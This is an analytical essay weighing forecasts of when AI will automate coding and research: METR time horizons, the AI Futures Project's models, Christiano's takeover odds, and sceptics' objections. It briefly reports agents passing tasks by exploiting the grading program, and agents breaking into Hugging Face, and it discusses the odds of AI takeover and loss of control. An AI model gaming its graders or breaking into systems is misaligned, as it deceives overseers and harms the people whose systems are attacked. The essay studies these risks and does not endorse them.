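The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used doubling times longer than 89 days. Kokotajlo chose 4 months and his colleague Eli Lifland 4.5, both down from 5.5. The seven-month average is out of date if progress sped up in 2024, but the 89-day figure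 will prove too short if the labs were getting a one-off gain from training models on problems that a computer can check.

A doubling might also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 somewhat less impressive, because the best models were then crossing that easy range. It has little effect on the recent trend, because Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily outside the range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond it. From that model to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in just under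 a year, or about one doubling every 97 days.

### From twelve hours to a working year

Suppose that an AI can take over a software engineer's job once it can do tasks that take a person a full working year, or 2,000 hours. From the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, that requires

log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings

and the date is February 2026 plus 7.4 times the doubling time. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon reaches a year in late 2027. At four months it gets there in mid-2028, and at seven months in mid-2030.

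An employer might want better than even odds that a model will complete a year of work. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours in May 2026, at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. Reaching 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, would take about 9.3 more doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2029. The table also gives dates for a shorter target and a longer one, calculated the same way.

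| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One working year, 50% success | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| One working year, 80% success | 9.3 | August 2028 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| Three working years, 80% success | 10.9 | Early 2029 | End of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

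A reader who accepts all of METR's published numbers can still get any date from the start of 2027 to 2032, depending partly on the success rate they require of the AI. That choice depends on how easily people can check the work. A 50% success rate is enough if a test suite can separate good programs from bad ones in minutes, because a company can run the AI several times and keep the version that works. Even 80% may be too low if only an expert can judge the result and needs weeks to do it.

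Errors in the starting point have little effect on the forecast date. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling choice that had inflated recent horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the date by five or six weeks if horizons double every four months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 6 hours, the delay would be only four months.

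Errors in the trend are much more serious, and METR cannot easily rule them out. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Few of those tasks were that long, so one or two lucky successes could change a model's score substantially. A working year is 125 times longer than 16 hours, so the last seven doublings of the extrapolation are beyond the range METR could measure reliably. If the trend continued after February, the best models had horizons of between 60 and 100 hours by November 2026, but METR could not have confirmed this with the old tasks.

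Cheating also complicates the scores, because an agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting the program that marks it, and METR has to decide whether to count that run as a failure, as a success or not at all. If a stricter rule halved every model's horizon, the forecast date would move later by one doubling time. But if newer models cheat more than older ones did, the rule also changes the slope of the trend line, and the error in the date grows with each doubling projected.

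The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four months per doubling he assumed. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update, so perhaps a third of the shift came from his new opinion about the required horizon. He had a reason for the change, but someone else could use Opus 4.6 for a week and arrive at a different estimate.

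Each doubling may also be easier than the last. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, since the second year requires few new skills. If AI is similar, the horizon will at some point grow faster than it would with any fixed doubling time, and all the dates in the table are too late. Forecasters call this superexponential growth and disagree sharply about how much of it to expect.

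### Newer measurements point in both directions

METR published an expanded set of tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more tasks without a single right answer. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

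Models did much worse when the tasks called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the result didn't surprise him. Designing tests of AI is close to METR's own job, and designing good experiments is a large part of AI research. These failures count more against the dates forecast for automated researchers than against those for automated coders, because a coder's work is easier for a computer to check.

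In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) disputes the extrapolation itself by comparing it with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark would suggest. The horizon inside OpenAI, meaning the length of task that models can complete, also grew much more slowly at 80% success from June to October 2026 than either the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario implies. Correcting a horizon that is several times too long would delay the forecast date by only a few doubling times, but a gap that widens every month would undermine the whole method.

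Four months is a short time to establish a growth rate, and Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google. He acknowledges using hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable detail. The strongest evidence of acceleration, released two weeks earlier, comes from Anthropic alone, so it and Naam's figures could both be accurate for the companies they cover.

### The AI Futures Project's model

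Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was about 50 pages long and set out his team's best guess, at each point, of what would happen next. In the story, AI companies automate AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence within that year. Because the story is so specific, it is easy to criticise and to compare with events. In August the team estimated that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

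The AI Futures Model is the group's attempt to calculate dates, and anyone can change its settings online. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model combines a projection of how fast effective compute will grow with an estimate of how much an automated coder will require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that requirement in three ways and combine the results, each using his own weights.

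Their original method used METR's time horizon, much as the calculation above does. They now say this method has "huge weaknesses". They can't tell what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and their dates vary widely with their views about superexponential growth. The horizon's advantage is that an outside organisation measures it.

The authors' favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

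date = today + doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months. He put the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

Kokotajlo had little firm evidence for his starting uplift of 2. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. He based the doubling time partly on staff surveys, in which uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one reported a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's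 coding tool, and the later one a geometric mean. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose five months after allowing for an unusually strong model and deferring partly to colleagues who expected slower growth.

The forecast date depends heavily on these inputs. With an uplift of 4 today and Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the formula gives September 2027. An uplift of 1.2 gives the spring of 2029, and 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. Outsiders can quickly check the formula, but they can't survey Anthropic's engineers to measure the uplift, and the engineers may not know how much faster they have become.

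The remaining method fits a curve between the leading AI company's annual revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The AI Futures Project reports that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and that the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The method also relies on a guess about how much revenue a company would be making when it first had an automated coder. Customers pay for AI that does useful work, so revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, but it also depends on prices, marketing and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The forecast uses revenue growth of 5 to 7 times a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold, on the expectation that growth will slow.

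All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the settings for each method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen settings that favoured their existing views. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his numbers for it.

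The authors then adjusted the model's output for things it leaves out. Lifland allowed for a shortage of training data and for mistakes in the model that nobody has found yet. Brendan Halstead thought the model too confident when it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and cut this to 60%. Their final forecasts in August were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
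|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people share a model, an office blog and most of their evidence, but their medians differ by more than two years and their cautious dates by forty years. Headlines usually feature Kokotajlo's forecast, which has the earliest and narrowest distribution. All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, an automated coder arriving later than forecast would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

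### The revision of November 2026

In early November METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later the AI Futures team moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

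They also moved to a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo still gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post of his in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

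The team gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. They reached their dates for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent rise in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
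| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of the feedback loop by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The full AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these results rest on overlapping evidence from Anthropic, so the six rows are much weaker evidence for 2027 than six independent results would be. Davidson's model also assumes that AI can keep improving rapidly through better software alone, which is a large part of what sceptics dispute.

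The February date in the last row calls for particular caution because it rests on a small share of the model's runs. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The team kept only the runs in which it did and looked at what happened next. This is correct if the model is sound and something unlikely has happened. But the low probability may mean that the model is bad, in which case there is no special reason to trust those runs. The 1.7 could also be too high, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. The team looked for what had gone wrong with their model and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later.

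This revision also made the forecast depend more on unpublished evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Anyone can still rerun the AI Futures team's calculations, but only METR and Anthropic have seen much of the evidence behind the figure that influenced the team most.

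Zvi found little in METR's report surprising. He argued that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when the labs were already saying much the same about their own pace. Yet he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. His reason is that the past observations are noisy, and on an exponential trend, small changes in how fast progress accelerates make a very large difference to the arrival date.

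By the end of the month, Kokotajlo was describing his own view less definitely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, but might also come in 2028 or 2029. The title of his team's update makes a much stronger claim, that the explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Christiano's odds

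Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI's staff in 2021 and has since headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, reached similar dates without relying on a published model. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe" one in three if development continues without slowing. He meant AI that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

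That is close to the low end of the AI Futures team's 35% to 65% for a similar level of AI before 2028, although Christiano's one-year window ends six weeks earlier. He also said that the risk of an AI takeover within the year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead at full speed. He made the longer case in a series of three lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). The introduction gives his chance of a takeover as something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

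These figures are roughly consistent. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year, multiplied by an even chance of a takeover, is about 17%, which fits "significantly more" than 10%. The comparison is inexact because a takeover could happen after the year ends or involve AI short of superintelligence.

Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes two recent reasons Christiano gave for moving his dates earlier. One was how well AI systems had begun to do on research problems in mathematics and computer science. Outsiders can check much of this, since mathematicians can read a proof whoever wrote it. The other was METR's redacted report on Anthropic. The AI Futures team also relied on that report, so their agreement with Christiano in November is weaker evidence than if they had used different sources. Christiano also said that the most obvious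 mistake in his past predictions was expecting slower progress. That is a reason for him to shorten his dates, but it doesn't establish by how much.

Christiano's one-in-three estimate is also easy to misreport. Patel headlined the interview with the claim that AI able to overthrow the government could be 12 months away, but by Christiano's own estimate, superintelligence probably won't exist by November 2027. He is asking for a pause because he thinks a one-in-three chance of something so dangerous is intolerable, and someone who put the chance at one in ten could agree with him.

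Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gives a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, and his median for full automation is 2040. He said the disagreement was about how far AI could improve itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo and Christiano expect better AI researchers to make up for most of that shortage by using what they have far more efficiently. Neither METR's time horizons nor its estimate for Anthropic settles this, because both cover a period when the labs were also buying far more computers every year.

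## The case that the dates are too early or unfounded

Erdil accepts that AI will eventually do nearly all work, but disagrees with Kokotajlo about when. Other critics say that nobody can estimate the danger, or call the warnings irresponsible or self-serving. These objections need different answers. A critic who expects AGI in 2035 has to explain what will delay it until then. Someone who says that nobody can know has less to explain, but can't also claim to know that the danger is small.

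### Researchers who left a lab and expect a longer wait

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who left for the second time in 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. One of his reasons is that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. A new employee gets better at the job every week, but a model starts each conversation with the same knowledge, apart from any notes that its users or software feed back to it.

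Karpathy also thinks poorly of reinforcement learning, the method behind recent reasoning models. In the simplest form, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that reached the right answer. A successful attempt can include wrong turns, and training reinforces those too because it uses only the final result. The problem gets worse on longer tasks, where training uses one result to judge hours of work.

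Andrej Karpathy learned from years of work on self-driving cars at Tesla to expect a long delay between an impressive demonstration and a reliable product. He calls this the "march of nines." Raising a success rate from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, and long jobs need the higher rates. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such jobs, while one who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%.

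The best reply uses METR's trend. Suppose that each step fails independently with probability e. Then the longest job a model completes half the time is about

H ≈ 0.69 / e steps

so one more nine makes the time horizon ten times as long. If horizons double every four months, that takes about 13 months. Karpathy could be right that every nine costs the same effort and still be wrong about the decade, because the labs are now putting in that effort much faster than a car company could. But METR's tasks are mostly software, so the reply works much better for an automated coder than for every economically valuable task.

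Karpathy gave his estimate a few months before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, with its 12-hour time horizon. That December he wrote on X that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He was clearly impressed by the new coding tools, but the post gave no new date for AGI.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that a system that can learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away. He doubts it will arrive sooner because today's models are poor at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like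 the first student, but to an even greater degree.

If he is right, benchmark scores are a poor guide to dates, because labs can train models on problems that resemble the tests, and the scores will rise faster than the models' usefulness. This would explain why a model that wins programming contests can fix one bug, create another, and then bring back the first when somebody complains. Sutskever concluded that bigger training runs won't be enough and that the field needs new ideas. Nobody can predict when those will come, so his range is wide. Its early end is not very reassuring, though, because five years from November 2025 is late 2030, less than a year after the median date that Lifland gave in August for an automated coder, which is a lesser milestone.

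Jerry Tworek is the least sceptical of these researchers. He joined OpenAI in 2019, worked on the project that became o1, its first reasoning model, and left in January 2026 to do risky basic research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises an interview in which he said he had once expected scaled-up reinforcement learning to lead directly to AGI, but it proved less powerful than he had hoped. He now thinks AGI also needs the ability to perceive through several senses and continual learning, which he regards as one of the last important pieces. The lack of these abilities is also among Karpathy's main complaints, but Tworek's estimate moved only slightly. He still thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2029, six years earlier than Karpathy's estimate.

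Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, has a more basic objection. He thinks that a system trained mainly to predict text does not learn how the physical world works, and so cannot foresee the results of its actions well enough to plan. He wants to train systems on video and other sensory data, and have them predict the gist of what happens next rather than every detail. He still held this view in September 2026, when Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His objection applies only to language models and does not give a date for AGI by other routes. If his own approach worked quickly, AGI could arrive early and he would still be right about language models.

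Believers in short timelines can reply to the idea of a missing ingredient by pointing to how much models have achieved without it. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released claimed solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per question. Because the problems were unsolved, nobody could have trained a model on the answers. This counts against the view that models only repeat techniques from problems they have already seen, although mathematics is unusually easy to practise and check.

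Their other reply is that continual learning is a research problem, so automated researchers could solve it. To get started, a lab might need only an AI that is very good at coding and running experiments, and editing training code doesn't require understanding the physical world. This could be right, but it is circular if a system must be able to learn on the job before it can do research. Human researchers spend months on a project and improve as they go. The 2027 dates depend more on whether a fresh model with good notes can replace them than on anything else Karpathy, Sutskever and Tworek raised.

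### The slower forecasts and their definitions

Surveys of larger groups give later dates than any of these men do, except at the far end of Sutskever's range. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on ordinary forecasting questions. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences.

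| Who | What they expect | Date | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tworek | AGI | Probably by 2029 | Early 2026 |
| Karpathy | AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person | About 2035 | October 2025 |
| Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | 2030 to 2045 | November 2025 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2042 | December 2024 |
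| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The expert panel's 2050 is easy to misquote because it is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly

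0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

and the panel's unconditional median is some years later than 2050. Combining two medians like this is only approximate, since different people may have given them.

The definition is also very demanding. An AI that beat nearly every professional in every desk job but one would not qualify, whereas Lifland's automated coder only has to take over one occupation. Part of the twenty-year gap between the two dates therefore comes from the different definitions. The short-timeline side would answer that the other occupations should follow within a year or two, because a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build systems that could do them. So the definitions explain the gap only if there is no intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute.

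The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 69 years to do every job. The respondents evidently did not have one worked-out timeline in mind, and the 2042 date probably doesn't reflect one either. The 2023 survey also predates the models of 2025 and 2026, and even the Forecasting Research Institute suspects that its own median expert is underestimating progress.

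These surveys still count against the claim that everyone who understands AI expects advanced AI within a few years, since many specialists didn't as recently as spring 2026. They are much weaker evidence that advanced AI will take until the 2040s, because respondents did not have to explain their reasoning.

### The argument that nobody can know

The most careful attack on the probabilities is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in July 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

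One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of cases a reference class. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

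Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can work out how much rarer larger ones are, and can estimate how large an impact it would take to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, whose future depends on inventions and laws.

Forecasters who have no other basis for an estimate can still appeal to their judgement, and say that people should trust it because their earlier estimates were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event unlike any before it. They conclude that forecasters of extinction aren't "drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

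Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures near zero. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

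A disagreement of this size matters for policy. A 1% risk to eight billion people means an expected loss of 80 million lives, enough to justify drastic restrictions. At 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000, and the case for those restrictions is far weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not limit people's freedom based on a number that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

They also argue that nobody could catch a forecaster who habitually overstated rare risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from the usual logarithmic score that the first is better. That is true of their example, in which the two forecast different events and most of the events aren't rare, but it exaggerates the difficulty. If a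 forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent rare events, about three should happen, and the chance that none will is only about 5%. A few hundred questions are therefore enough to expose someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. The main obstacle is finding that many questions that are enough like extinction by AI.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a forecasting project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made forecasting skill measurable. In the project, AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Small disasters happen often enough to check the forecasts against, and they may reveal something about the risk of large ones, much as small asteroids do for large asteroids. The systems put the chance that AI kills about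 a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hubinger puts the chance that it kills everyone at more than 10% within a decade, which is at least twice the systems' 2050 estimate, for a worse outcome and over a much shorter period.

The low figures don't refute him, because few forecasting questions are less ordinary than extinction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines as questions become less ordinary.

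The software engineer Jake Gold makes the complaint about numbers more bluntly in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He worries that the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and takes it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Hinton, whose own figures are in the same range, seems to share his doubts about the method. Harford quotes him as saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

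People can also misread an estimate that covers more outcomes than they think. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year. Shlegeris included wars, released bioweapons and other collateral damage, which most people would survive, so his estimate was not a forecast of extinction within a year.

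Believers in short timelines can accept most of this argument, because it concerns the probability of extinction and not the date of a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful", and say that a good record on such forecasts is evidence of skill, but they worry about vague definitions. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by exam results. Kokotajlo's definitions of a superhuman coder and researcher are much more demanding, although it may be hard to tell when a company would rather fire its engineers than stop using its AI.

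A reader commenting under the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or that restrictions are likely to increase the risk, yet they claim both. Their defence is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the danger, and people who think AI companies are imposing a risk on everyone else will put the burden of proof on the companies.

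Finally, some forecasters have changed their minds since 2024 in response to evidence, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people's estimates mostly reflect their prior beliefs. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), but he now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His probability is still a judgement, but he gave reasons that others can debate, including AI's results in mathematics.

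### Why a capable AI might change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument that would apply even if the capability dates were right. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people take it up, not a new species with plans of its own. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

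Adopting a technology is slow because somebody has to turn a model into a product, companies have to reorganise their work around it, and regulators have to allow it. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the bottlenecks between capability and impact would take decades to clear, "not months or years". He was objecting to people in the technology industry who see rising numbers on their charts and conclude that human labour will soon be unnecessary. In *at a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one as claiming that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". If so, there is no crunch time, because the world will not be very different the week after somebody builds AGI.

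Economic data have fitted this view fairly well so far. In the spring of 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with its proponents about safety, acknowledged that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI. These conditions make predictions of mass unemployment within a year or two look weaker.

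The argument is much less effective against Coxon's fears. Part of the reason, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, is that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. For misuse, they argue instead that society can make itself resilient by spreading its defences widely. The limit on the adoption argument must also apply to an AI system that causes harm unprompted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't have to wait for any company to change its workflow.

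The usual delays also don't apply to research inside a lab. OpenAI can start using a new model before it has a product, customers or a regulator's approval. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the main reply from the short-timeline side. It argues that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement in the next 2 to 10 years and come out capable enough to make calculations about what AI can't do "moot". That window is much wider than the one the team gave in November 2026. A superintelligence could presumably find ways round slow customers, or do without them. But this reply assumes that the loop works, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that as well. In August 2026 they published evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

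### What Marcus accepts and what he disputes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, said that Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but found Coxon's account of how people think inside two leading labs "disconcerting (and plausible)". Both comments are from the first response quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

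Two days after the thread, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) told the CNN presenter and everyone else not to worry about extinction by 2030. Marcus distinguished what Coxon had seen for himself in about three years at the two companies from what was speculation or outside his expertise. He also defended Coxon against personal attacks. People had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, and described him as an entry-level employee although he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

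His most interesting objection, as Talking Points Memo reports it, is that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields the disaster would have to come from. A pretraining researcher knows how fast models improve, but may not know how hard it is to make a pathogen, spread it and reach the last isolated village. Extinction would be very hard to cause, and a biologist or an epidemiologist might see obstacles that a programmer overlooks.

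The usual answer is that people could expect a superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity without knowing how, just as anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. The analogy works only if intelligence matters as much in the world as it does in chess, where the two sides start with equal pieces and neither has to build anything. It is a fair reply to someone who demands a detailed account of how the disaster would happen. But it doesn't support a deadline such as 2030, because that depends on how long things take to build, test and deploy, which the missing experts would know about.

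Marcus also distrusts the benchmarks. In 2025 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised METR's chart of time horizons, arguing that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine, that a 50% success rate is an odd standard, and that results on software tasks are weak evidence about other work. The objection to the 50% standard is the easiest to answer, because using METR's 80% horizons delays the working-year forecast by only about a year if horizons double every four months. Fithian's reanalysis partly supports the objection about human time, but only for tasks much shorter than the best models can now manage. The objection about other kinds of work is still a good one, and METR's own November results on judgement strengthened it.

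The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that extends from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and is limited by its need for knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever one calls the difference, and that if this continues some later model will surpass people. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019. This is a good argument against being confident that progress is about to stop, but Alexander concludes only that AI will overtake people "at some point". Pinker's point about experiments matters more for the dates, since an AI that must wait for the results of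 large training runs can't speed up research without limit.

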